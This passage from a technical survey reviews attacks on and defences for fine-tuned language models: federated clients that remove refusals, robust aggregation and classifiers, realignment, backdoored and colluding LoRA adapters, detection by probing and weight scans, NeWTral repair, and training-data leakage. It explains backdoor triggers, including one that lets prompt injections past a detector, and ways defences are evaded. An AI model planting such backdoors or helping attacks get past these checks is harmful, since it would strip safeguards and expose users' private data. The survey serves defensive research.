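where $\bar\Delta$ is the average update. It drops the clients with the highest scores and averages the rest. If four updates lie at 0, 0, 0 and 4 along $v$, their average is 1 and their scores are 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the fourth goes first. The server has to decide in advance how many clients to drop.

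ClippedClustering first shortens any update longer than was typical in earlier rounds. It then divides the clients into two groups by the direction of their updates and averages only the larger group's updates.

### Results with medical, maths and mixed data

Li and colleagues tested these rules on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with LoRA, 12 honest clients and three malicious ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after 20 rounds, first on AdvBench and then on JailbreakBench. The columns differ in the data the honest clients trained on.

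| Rule | Medical questions | Maths problems | Six clients with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5% / 86.0% | 49.5% / 36.1% | 77.5% / 77.4% |
| Median | 84.5% / 82.7% | 40.5% / 30.7% | 80.0% / 81.8% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% / 77.4% | 46.5% / 31.7% | 76.0% / 72.4% |
| DnC | 1.0% / 1.2% | 85.5% / 85.4% | 82.5% / 87.7% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% / 1.9% | 3.0% / 3.5% | 81.0% / 88.3% |

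The median and geometric median made little difference in any setting, probably because the attackers followed the normal training procedure and sent few extreme values. When all the honest clients had medical questions, DnC and ClippedClustering kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 2%, and the model still learned the medical task. With mixed honest clients, every aggregation rule left ASR above 70%.

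Li and colleagues blame the differences between the honest clients' data. This explanation is plausible for ClippedClustering. If it put the six maths clients in one group and the six medical clients and three attackers in the other, it would keep the second, larger group, and the attackers' share would rise from 20% to 33%.

Mixed data can't be the whole explanation, because DnC also failed when every honest client trained on maths problems. ASR reached about 85%, far above plain averaging. DnC may have dropped honest clients whose updates varied more than the attackers' did. But dropping three of them would raise the attackers' share only from 20% to 25%, which seems too little to explain the increase. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so chance may have played a part. ClippedClustering worked well on the same data. It also kept medical accuracy at 53.0%, compared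 with 26.2% for plain averaging, so its low ASR wasn't caused by the model losing the ability to answer.

Ye and colleagues tested six robust aggregation rules, including the median, DnC and Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours. They report in the abstract that these rules improved safety by at most 4 percentage points, but their tables show gains of up to 5 points when the classifier MD-Judge rated the answers and up to 15 when they searched the answers for refusal phrases. Even in the best results, the model was far less safe than one trained without attackers.

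Choosing three clients at random each round made defence especially hard. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three would be malicious by chance, and a rule that trusts the majority would then favour the attackers.

The effect of robust aggregation also depends on the base model. Tao and colleagues tested seven robust aggregation rules with the same sampling and share of attackers. None of them helped much on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B, DnC raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 67% with one combination of data, recovering nearly half of what the attack had removed.

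### FedGraph looks for agreement

All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity between updates is a better sign of an attack, because attackers who share a goal send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary with their data. Removing outliers therefore tends to remove honest clients.

One experiment used ten clients, up to four of which planted a backdoor. On one task, two existing filters, FLAME and FreqFed, caught between 1% and 45% of the malicious clients, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 40% to 62% of the honest ones. Such a filter can make an attack stronger by increasing the attackers' share of the remaining clients. For example, if it removes three of six honest clients and one of four attackers, the attackers' share rises from 40% to 50%.

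FedGraph connects two clients in a network if their updates point in very similar directions. It describes each client by three numbers: how many connections it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. It clusters the clients by these numbers, requires the main cluster to contain more than half of them, and gives the outliers no weight. On the same task, it caught at least 92.5% of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the honest ones.

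The jailbreak experiments are the most relevant to refusals, because those attacks worked about as well without the trigger as with it. Across three models, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 28% to 64% with plain averaging and from 0% to 21% with FedGraph, so the abstract's figure of "below 10%" holds in most of these tests but not all.

The evidence that FedGraph preserves usefulness is odd. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, and found 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would score 32,000. Either training had wrecked the undefended model or something went wrong in the measurement.

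FedGraph also relies on detecting agreement between several attackers with a common goal. This agreement is absent when only one client is malicious, and honest clients with nearly identical tasks may agree just as closely.

### Safe-FedLLM's classifier

Tao and colleagues take a supervised approach in *Safe-FedLLM*. Before federated training starts, they simulate clients with honest and harmful data and record how training changes the LoRA matrices in the model's first layer. They use only the thin matrices that start at zero. They join the changes into one long vector $x$ and fit a linear classifier:

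$$s = \sigma\!\left(a\cdot\frac{x}{\|x\|} + c\right)$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are learned, and $s$ is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. Dividing by the length of $x$ makes $s$ depend on the update's direction but not its size.

During federated training, the classifier's output determines a trust weight $w_i$ for each client. The server multiplies this by the client's number of examples $n_i$ when it averages:

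$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

The server skips a round if the average trust weight is very low, because dividing by the total weight would restore the attackers' influence.

The method has three variants, which differ in how they set $w_i$. Step-Level classifies the client's adapter after every local training step. If $h_i$ steps look honest and $m_i$ look malicious, it updates two running totals:

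$$\alpha_i \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha_i + h_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta_i + m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\beta_i}$$

If a client's totals start at zero and two of its ten steps look honest in the first round, its weight is 0.20. If only one of ten looks honest in the next round, the totals become 2.9 and 16.6, and the weight falls to 0.15.

Client-Level classifies only the finished update. It sets $w_i = 1 - g(s_i)$, averaged over the rounds in which the client took part, where $g$ rises from about 0.01 to 0.87. A client classified as malicious with certainty therefore keeps a weight of about 0.13, compared with 0.99 for one that is clearly honest. If three of ten clients are such attackers, their combined share of the total weight falls from 30% to about 5.5%.

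Shadow-Level has each client train a second adapter that never enters the shared model and exists only for inspection. If a fraction $\rho_i$ of its training steps look malicious, the weight is

$$w_i = (1-\rho_i)^7$$

One suspicious step in ten roughly halves the client's weight, to 0.48, and five in ten reduce it to 0.008.

The table shows the percentage of AdvBench answers that MD-Judge rated safe when three of ten clients were malicious. "Best other rule" is the highest score among the seven robust aggregation rules.

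| Defence | Llama, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | Llama, WildChat and machine-written | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | Qwen, WildChat and machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 52.7 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Plain averaging | 14.8 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| Best other rule | 20.6 | 6.0 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Step-Level | 76.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 95.4 |
| Client-Level | 66.0 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 95.8 |
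| Shadow-Level | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

Shadow-Level restored safety to about the level seen without an attack in all four cases. The other two variants mostly did too, but they did worse than DnC on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

The difference probably arises because the shared model keeps changing. The updates change with it, so the classifier, which Tao and colleagues trained on early rounds, becomes less precise. For Step-Level and Client-Level, they therefore fix the weights after round 20 of 100. The shadow adapter is separate from the shared model and avoids most of this drift. On Llama, Shadow-Level caught over 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones, whereas Step-Level wrongly flagged 5% to 18%. Shadow-Level also raised GPU memory use from about 21 to 41 gigabytes and added five minutes to the usual two and a half hours of training.

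### Can a server recognise malicious updates?

These results seem to contradict Ye and colleagues, who argue that a server can't distinguish malicious clients by their parameters.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups compared updates. Ye and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between clients' updates in round 100, which weighs all coordinates together. Two vectors of 100 entries, each 1 or −1, that differ in a single entry have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet a classifier that has learned from labelled examples to use that entry separates them perfectly. The timing also differs, since Tao and colleagues rely mainly on early rounds, or on a shadow adapter that doesn't drift.

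Both findings can be right, because malicious updates may contain a recognisable signal that an unsupervised comparison misses. It is still unclear whether the classifier has learned to recognise harmful training in general or only particular datasets. Tao and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but they trained and tested the classifier on the same four collections, two honest and two harmful. They did not test it on harmful data from a new source, or on honest clients with unfamiliar data, such as hospital notes, which it might mistake for an attack. The classifier also works only for the base model it was trained on, and all clients must start LoRA from the same random values.

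Tao and colleagues did not run the harder test of an attacker who knows about the defence. Shadow-Level looks particularly exposed, because the client trains and reports the adapter that the server inspects. In these experiments, malicious clients chose bad data but otherwise followed the protocol, so the adapters they reported were genuine. A client that breaks the protocol could send a shadow adapter unrelated to its real update, and the server would have no obvious way to check. Step-Level has a similar problem, since the server must trust the client's account of its intermediate steps. Client-Level evaluates the same update that enters the average, so its evidence is more trustworthy, but it was the weakest variant on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

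A defence that needs no labelled attacks might cope better with unfamiliar ones. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares each client's changes to the normalisation layers with the median change across clients seen so far. It then checks whether the current clients form one group or two and, if there are two, keeps the group closer to the median. With 200 clients, 40% of them training on corrupted text, the resulting models predicted text better than with any of six other defences. But the paper does not measure refusals, and it excludes attackers who imitate honest changes. The method also doesn't transfer directly to LoRA, which normally leaves the normalisation layers frozen, so the server would have no changes to compare.

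Participants or a server can also test what an update does. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a system without a central server, in which participants measure how often the model refuses test prompts with a received adapter applied, then take a majority vote on the adapter. A central server, which holds the base model, could run a similar test on each client's update before averaging. This would take more computing time than a linear classifier, but the server would be testing the update it was about to use.

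All the defences so far require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation deliberately hides to protect the clients' privacy.

### Realignment after training

The server can also retrain the model to refuse harmful requests after federated fine-tuning ends, to counter any malicious updates that got through. This doesn't require identifying the attackers or detecting an attack, and it can be done even if the server received only the combined updates.

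Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the final adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. They compared three sources for these examples: public datasets, a separate language model, and the attacked model itself. In the last two cases, the model wrote the requests and then answered them. To harmful requests, they added a reminder that the question is dangerous and needs a safe response. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench answers that MD-Judge rated safe.

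| Honest and harmful data | No attack | Attack | Public datasets | Separate model | Attacked model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat, machine-written | 66.2 | 11.4 | 34.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 |
| WildChat, machine-written | 43.3 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 62.1 |

The largest improvement is 69 percentage points in the abstract but nearly 72 in the table. Using data from a separate model made the result safer than a model trained without any attack. Data generated by the attacked model itself worked almost as well in some cases, so that model could still write safe answers when reminded to. Helpfulness on MT-Bench fell by at most 0.3 points out of ten with the separate model's data and 0.4 with the attacked model's own.

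Ye and colleagues used the same generated set of harmful questions for both the machine-written attack and the defence. This could have inflated these results, because a real server wouldn't know the attackers' questions. But the gains were about as large when the attackers used BeaverTails, so the overlap probably made little difference.

After the server realigned the model with a separate model's data, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference to safety. Plain averaging and the six robust rules all ended between 82% and 88% safe. Realignment also helped when there was no attack, raising the WildChat model's safety from 43% to 75%, so a server would have reason to realign routinely.

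Li and colleagues got similar safety results with models that already refused harmful requests. In the last few rounds of federated training, they simulated realignment by having three extra clients train on safety conversations while the other clients were inactive. ASR fell below 10% on all three models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3% of its accuracy on the medical questions and 20% on maths problems.

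Their abstract overstates the loss in this example when it says that realignment "significantly sacrifices" accuracy on the target task. The target task was medical questions, and the large loss was in maths, which the clients weren't training the model to do. That loss could still matter to a federation that needs a general-purpose model. Ye and colleagues included ordinary requests in their realignment data, which may be why helpfulness fell so little in their experiments.

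Realignment won't always work this well. In centralized training, Zhang and colleagues found that it only partly repaired misaligned models and often slightly reduced their utility. The federated attacks may be easier to reverse because updates from honest clients dilute them, but no direct comparison has confirmed this.

Safety data also covers only the problems that the server's operator anticipates, so it won't contain a backdoor's secret trigger. Adding refusals to the data also won't correct the attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. To detect that attack, the operator would have to test a wide range of harmless requests too.

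### Filtering examples at the clients

An honest client can also collect harmful examples, either by accident or because someone planted them in its data sources. Dropping that client's whole update would waste its good examples. If every client has some bad data, the server may find no unusual update to drop.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, address planted backdoors of this kind. A typical backdoor connects many different inputs to one fixed output, so the poisoned examples push the model in similar ways. ProtegoFed looks for this similarity once, before training begins:

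1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using a small LoRA matrix in the last layer.
2. It converts the gradients into frequencies, much as image compression does, and clusters the examples.
3. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster, which is an average and not a real record.
4. The server clusters these centres and returns the centre of the main group.
5. Each client adds that point to its own data, clusters again, and keeps only the examples that end up in the same cluster as the point.

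Without the exchange with the server, a client with mostly poisoned data would mistake the poison for its normal data. In one test, poisoned examples made up 70% of the data at six in ten clients, split between two backdoors. The clients found 11% of the poisoned examples without the server's correction and 99% with it.

In ProtegoFed's main tests, 10% of the data on each of the 25 clients was poisoned. Across 16 combinations of dataset and attack, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all of them. FreqFed, which filters updates at the server, left the attack success rate above 90% in 13 of the 16. On entirely clean data, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the filtering took about 13 seconds.

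Zhao and colleagues also tested a backdoor designed to be harder to detect. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was less than 1% even without a defence. Malicious clients were a bigger problem. When 40% of clients ignored the filter and sent poisoned updates, ASR was about 40% with ProtegoFed alone and zero when the server also used FreqFed.

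ProtegoFed probably protects refusals less well. In these tests every triggered question led to the same sentence, whereas ordinary harmful fine-tuning pairs many requests with many different answers. The harmful examples may therefore not share the pattern that the filter looks for.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a 25-million-parameter classifier, small enough to run on a phone, to imitate Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety model. Each client uses the classifier to check requests for harm before training. When it flags one, the client keeps the request but trains the model to prefer a standard refusal over the original answer. In the simple model of 15 hospitals, a client that had pushed the shared model towards complying with harmful requests would instead push it towards refusing them.

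Zhu and colleagues tested FedDetox on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ten clients and about 16,000 examples, 40% of them harmful. Without the filter, an automated jailbreak method succeeded on 77% of its targets. With the filter, ASR on the plain requests in AdvBench was 14%. These are different tests, so the gap overstates the filter's effect. The classifier had to recognise harmful requests from collections that were not its main training sources, which is a more realistic test than the one used for Safe-FedLLM's classifier. But the filter runs on the client's own device, so a malicious client can leave it out.

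## Malicious adapters on public sharing sites

Anyone can upload an adapter to a public sharing site, and anyone else can load it onto their own copy of the base model. In federated fine-tuning, by contrast, a server can at least screen what participants send. The best-known sharing site is the Hugging Face Hub. Lelle (2026) points out in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that such sites hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often deploy one after only a quick check.

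Adapters are well suited to spreading harmful behaviour because they are small and easy to try. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that few people would adopt a whole model from an unknown developer, whereas trying an unknown adapter takes almost no effort. A malicious base model can also do damage, for instance by leaking the data that someone later tunes it on, but people have to adopt it first.

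People download an adapter to do better at some task, so they are likely to check task performance. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an earlier version of the same work, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor would affect that performance. They trained a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B, which raised accuracy on a maths benchmark from 27.7% to 30.2%, and planted a different backdoor in each of two copies. Both copies still scored between 29% and 30%. With one copy, the model named a particular company in 92.5% of its answers to questions about a competitor, up from zero. With the other, it answered questions about a politician so negatively that the average positivity rating fell from 76 to 32 out of 100. A programming adapter gave similar results.

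Making an adapter both harmful and useful takes some care. *JailbreakLoRA* notes that the two goals tend to interfere with each other during training, so poor task scores may reveal a badly made malicious adapter.

### Careless, openly unsafe and backdoored adapters

A careless publisher may train an adapter on medical or legal texts without including safety examples. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, measured the effect on seven pre-trained models that had no safety alignment. With adapters trained only on professional data, the models answered 69.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. Because the models had no safety alignment to begin with, the adapters failed to add safety rather than removing it. Ordinary tuning data can also weaken refusals in a model that already refuses harmful requests, as the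 Alpaca experiments showed. A user can detect either problem by sending harmful requests to the combined model.

Other publishers deliberately make adapters that remove a model's refusals, and advertise them as such. Arazzi and colleagues found five of these on the Hub, and another adapter made to give risky financial advice. People who download such adapters usually know what they do, so the danger is mainly to others.

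An adapter with a hidden trigger is harder to catch because it behaves normally in ordinary tests. Lelle built one for a security tool that detects prompt injections, instructions planted in a text to hijack the model reading it. The adapter labelled an injection harmless when a certain citation of a technical standard came before it, so anyone who knew the trigger could get past the tool. Twenty-five poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, made the trigger work on all 60 test injections. Without the trigger, the adapter was 95.7% accurate, the same as a clean one.

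### What sharing sites check

Hugging Face scans every upload for known malware, for passwords and access keys left in by mistake, and for malicious code in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Outside companies add further scans. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, Protect AI's Guardian looks for pickle files and other formats that attackers can exploit in this way. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a scanner from JFrog that analyses any code it finds in a file. As of July 2026, Hugging Face listed no security feature that tests a model's behaviour, such as whether it still refuses harmful requests.

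These scans protect the computer that opens the file. An adapter that removes refusals can pass every scan because its harmful part is just numbers, not code. A site could run each adapter on a standard set of harmful requests and publish the result beside the download. That would expose most adapters whose harmful behavior isn't hidden, but the site would have to run the base model for every upload, and the test would still miss behavior that appears only with a hidden trigger.

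### Merging adapters

Users often combine adapters, for example one for medical knowledge and one for a style of writing. If both change the same weight matrix, the result is

$$W' = W + A_1B_1^{\top} + A_2B_2^{\top}$$

If two adapters change different matrices, merging them leaves each one's changes exactly as its publisher trained them. *LoRATK* shows that an attacker can use this to spread a backdoor by training one malicious adapter and merging it with many useful ones that other people have published. The merging requires no further training, and each merged adapter keeps the ability that makes people want to download it.

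Li and colleagues repeated this attack in their survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98–99% of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% after it. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by only one percentage point, to about 72.4%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused at most 2% of the requests even before the merge, so its attack success rate (ASR) of about 95% is little evidence of the attack's effect.

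Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for key phrases and did not report how often the merged model refused without the trigger. Their result therefore shows that the harmful behaviour survives merging, but not how well the merged adapter hides it.

With *LoRATK*, one file contains the whole backdoor, so a good enough test of that file could find it. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes adapters that look harmless alone but remove the model's safety when combined. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses a request whenever an internal signal of harm is above 0.5, and a request produces a signal of 1.0. An adapter that lowers the signal by 0.3 leaves it at 0.7, and the model still refuses. Two such adapters together lower it to 0.4, and the model complies. Real networks are more complicated, but testing each adapter separately can fail for the same reason.

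Testing every combination of adapters quickly becomes impractical. A collection of $n$ adapters contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 adapters give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A site with 100,000 adapters for the same base model would have about five billion pairs, which would take one machine about 158 years to test at one second per pair.

Testing is easier for users, because they need to check only the combination they are about to run, though they would have to do so again whenever they added or replaced an adapter.

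### Probing behaviour and scanning weights

Lelle tried two ways to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The first, behavioural probing, puts many different phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter labels the result harmless. If $r_p$ is this rate for phrase $p$ and there are $m$ phrases, one warning sign is a large gap between the highest rate and the average:

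$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

For one backdoored adapter, the most effective phrase worked 53% of the time, while the average across phrases was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 points. A high average is also a warning sign, because a strong backdoor often responds to several related phrases.

The other method, weight scanning, doesn't run the model at all. For each weight matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it calculates the typical size of the adapter's change to an entry:

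$$\frac{\|AB^{\top}\|_F}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It then measures how much this size varies between matrices. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it varied more in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one. The scan takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The table shows how many backdoored adapters each method caught when its limits were set to flag none of the clean ones. Each base model had four clean adapters.

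| Method | Base model | Backdoored adapters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, some phrases related to the trigger | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 |
| Probing, no phrases related to the trigger | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25 or 26 of 30 |
| Weight scan | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 |
| Weight scan, best of 19 statistics | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9 of 19 |

The absence of false alarms means little, because Lelle chose the limits using the same four clean adapters. In a later experiment with a different trigger and a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the limit of 0.025. This exceeded the gap for a typical clean adapter by the equivalent of about one answer in 60. A site that screened thousands of adapters would need a much larger clean sample to set a useful limit.

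Probing also depends on guessing roughly what the trigger is. The backdoored Qwen adapters responded to almost any citation from the same series of standards, but rarely to similar citations from other organisations. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded mainly to the first word of the trigger phrase. When Lelle removed all phrases related to the second trigger from the list, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031, too close to the clean adapter's gap of 0.029 to tell them apart, although the trigger itself worked 67% to 90% of the time.

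Within these limits, probing transferred well to other models. With the cutoffs set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it flagged all six backdoored adapters that Lelle tested on Qwen 2.5 7B and all three on Llama 3.2 1B, and it cleared the one clean adapter tested on each.

The weight scan transferred badly. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a random backdoored adapter scored higher than a random clean one only 64.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The random starting weights affected the score more than the backdoor did. With the limit set for rank 16, the scan also missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and wrongly flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A scanner can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and adjust for it. But Lelle's adapters all had the same task and training length, while adapters on a public site vary in both.

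A more elaborate scanner, PEFTGuard, uses a classifier trained on the weights of clean and backdoored adapters. According to Li and colleagues, it was almost perfect on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters but needs retraining for each model architecture. It detected none of the adapters made by a later attack called CBA, so passing a weight scan is weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

Backdoors may be easier to disable than to detect. When Liu and colleagues removed the maths adapter's changes to the feed-forward part of the network, the share of answers naming the planted company fell from 92.5% to 35%, while maths accuracy stayed at about 30%. Lelle found the same part important in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Replacing some of its signals with those from a clean adapter cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while the same replacement in part of the attention mechanism never brought it below 47%.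 Removing the feed-forward changes is an easy precaution if the adapter still works without them, but it only partly disabled the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' test, and other backdoors may depend on different parts of the network.

### Neural Weight Translation

A user who finds that an adapter does not refuse harmful requests may still want its medical or legal knowledge. Retraining on safety data can restore refusals, but the user may have no such data, and the training can damage that knowledge. Arazzi and colleagues developed Neural Weight Translation (NeWTral), which instead converts the adapter's weights directly.

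The translator was trained on pairs of adapters, ten pairs in each of eight professional fields. The safe adapter in each pair had the same training data as the unsafe one, plus safety examples. The translator learned to predict the safe adapter's weights from the unsafe adapter's. It can convert an adapter it has never seen in a single pass, without any text data.

NeWTral blends two translators. One makes small changes and preserves knowledge well, and the other makes large changes and restores more refusals. For each thin matrix $X$ in the adapter, the result is

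$$X' = (1-g)\,T_{\text{small}}(X) + g\,T_{\text{large}}(X)$$

A small network computes $g$, a value between 0 and 1, from simple statistics of the matrix and its position in the model. If the two translators give 0.10 and 0.30 for an entry and $g$ is 0.25, the new value is 0.15. The blend matters because the large-change translator on its own made adapters from different fields nearly identical and lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points.

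The correction also has to differ between adapters. Arazzi and colleagues compared the weight changes that made adapters for different fields safe and found them almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03. That may explain why Safe LoRA, which applies one fixed projection, left the attack success rate at 54% in a comparison where NeWTral reduced it to 10%.

NeWTral lowered average ASR from about 70% to 13% across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Its reported 88% "knowledge fidelity" measures how closely the repaired adapter's answers to harmless questions resemble the original's. Accuracy on those questions fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, close to the 2.8-point loss for adapters trained with safety data from the start. When Arazzi and colleagues left a whole field out of the translator's training, ASR in that field rose by less than seven points on each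 of the four models tested.

The gains were much smaller on 14 adapters downloaded from the Hub. The share of harmful, coherent answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, and the other two got worse by at most six points. The adapter for risky financial advice improved most, from 63% to 16%. Five of the adapters were made to remove refusals from aligned chat models, but Arazzi and colleagues tested them on pre-trained versions. The results for these five therefore don't show how well the repair would work in normal use.

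Each base model needs its own translator, and an adapter of a different rank needs converting first. The tests used ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks, so they don't show whether translation would remove a hidden trigger.

NeWTral is meant for adapters whose publishers did not plan for it. Arazzi and colleagues also simulated a publisher who has a copy of the translator and designs an adapter to resist it. After repair, that adapter answered 85% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the manipulation. Arazzi and colleagues propose releasing the translator as a public download, which would give attackers the copy they need. The manipulation moved the weights in roughly the opposite direction to the translator's correction, which is a recognisable pattern, but they have not built a detector based on it.

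## How fine-tuned models and updates leak their training data

A hospital can leak its discharge notes by publishing an adapter tuned on them or by sending model updates to a federation, even if it never shares the notes themselves. Training adjusts the weights to fit particular records, and an attacker can sometimes recover those records from the weights or the updates. The attacker may have the finished model, may have prepared the base model in advance, or may see the updates during training.

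### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive even when the text is not. For example, if a clinic that treats only one disease fine-tuned the model on its patients' letters, learning that a person's letter was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

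The simplest test uses the loss, averaged over a record's tokens. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, but they also have a low loss on any predictable text. Suppose a discharge note has a loss of 3.0 under the base model and 2.2 under the tuned model, while a standard appointment letter has losses of 1.2 and 1.1. Judging by the tuned model alone, the attacker would pick the letter. It is better to measure how much tuning lowered the loss:

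$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{base}}(x) - L_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

The note scores 0.8 and the letter 0.1, so the note is more likely to have been in the training data. This comparison takes the attacker very little effort, because an adapter works only with its base model, which is usually public.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried 15 attacks on models tuned with LoRA. They tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on news classification, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 or 10,000 records per task. For each task, they tested the attacks on 512 records used in training and 512 that were not. The attacker had a copy of the tuned model and could read its internal values, as anyone can with a published adapter.

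Researchers often measure an attack's success by its AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. The best attacks on Llama-2 reached 0.765 for news, 0.721 for conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. Comparison with the base model helped some attacks more than others. The strongest attack on the medical questions focuses on the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, and the comparison raised its AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. The plain loss test improved only from 0.600 to 0.609 on the same data.

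These figures come from models trained for three passes through the data, a conservative setting in which they still did well on new text. After ten passes, the best AUC approached 1.0, especially for Llama-2. Ran and colleagues point out that the earlier work concluding that LoRA-tuned models resist membership inference used only one attack.

An AUC of 0.775 doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to be right when they identify a patient's record as training data. Suppose an attacker has 101,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. An attack with this AUC might flag 60% of the training records and 20% of the others. That makes 600 correct flags and 20,000 false ones, so only 3% are correct. Another attack might flag just 5% of the training records but only 0.01% of the others, which makes 50 correct flags and ten false ones. The second attack is much more dangerous to the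 people it identifies, even if its AUC is lower.

The more useful measure is therefore the share of training records an attack identifies at a very low false-alarm rate, but this is not one of the three main metrics in *LoRA-Leak*. With 512 records from outside the training set, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, so a test of this size couldn't measure how well an attack works at the lower rates that matter most.

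The choice of which matrices to tune had a large effect on leakage. With about the same number of trainable parameters, tuning only the feed-forward matrices of Llama-2 on news gave an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.597 for tuning only the attention query, key and value matrices. Leaving out the two most revealing feed-forward matrices lowered the best AUC to between 0.620 and 0.654 across the three tasks, though the model did somewhat worse on the medical questions. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95% and left performance fairly stable. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had no effect.

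All these attacks need information such as the loss, which Ran and colleagues say the hosted interfaces of OpenAI and Hugging Face do not provide. The risk is therefore greatest for adapters that have been published or copied.

### Base models prepared to reveal later training data

Membership inference can only confirm that a record the attacker already has was in the training data, but a malicious publisher of an open-weight model may be able to recover records it has never seen.

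*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a publisher plants a backdoor in a model before releasing it. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private pairs of queries and answers, and offers the result to the public. The publisher then sends the company's model a secret instruction, and the model repeats queries from the company's data. The publisher only needs to be able to send the fine-tuned model questions and read its answers, and doesn't need access to its weights.

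The queries in a fine-tuning dataset can be more valuable than the answers. Someone who has the queries can get answers from another strong model or from experts, but it is hard to guess which queries the company considered worth training on.

The study used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each downstream dataset had 5,000 examples, either general instructions or a mix of these and financial questions. In the realistic setting, where the attacker knew nothing about the company's data, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. With Qwen2.5-32B, the figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every query and how many queries began with each word.

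The company would probably not notice the backdoor in ordinary tests, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on MMLU with or without it. Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect it by asking the tuned model, in plain words, to repeat its training queries. This recovered 26.7% of the queries from one backdoored model and 4.6% from a normal one, a large enough gap to justify suspicion. But the check depends on how closely the request resembles the secret instruction, which the company doesn't know. With a different backdoor, the same request recovered only 6.2%, too close to the normal figure to justify suspicion.

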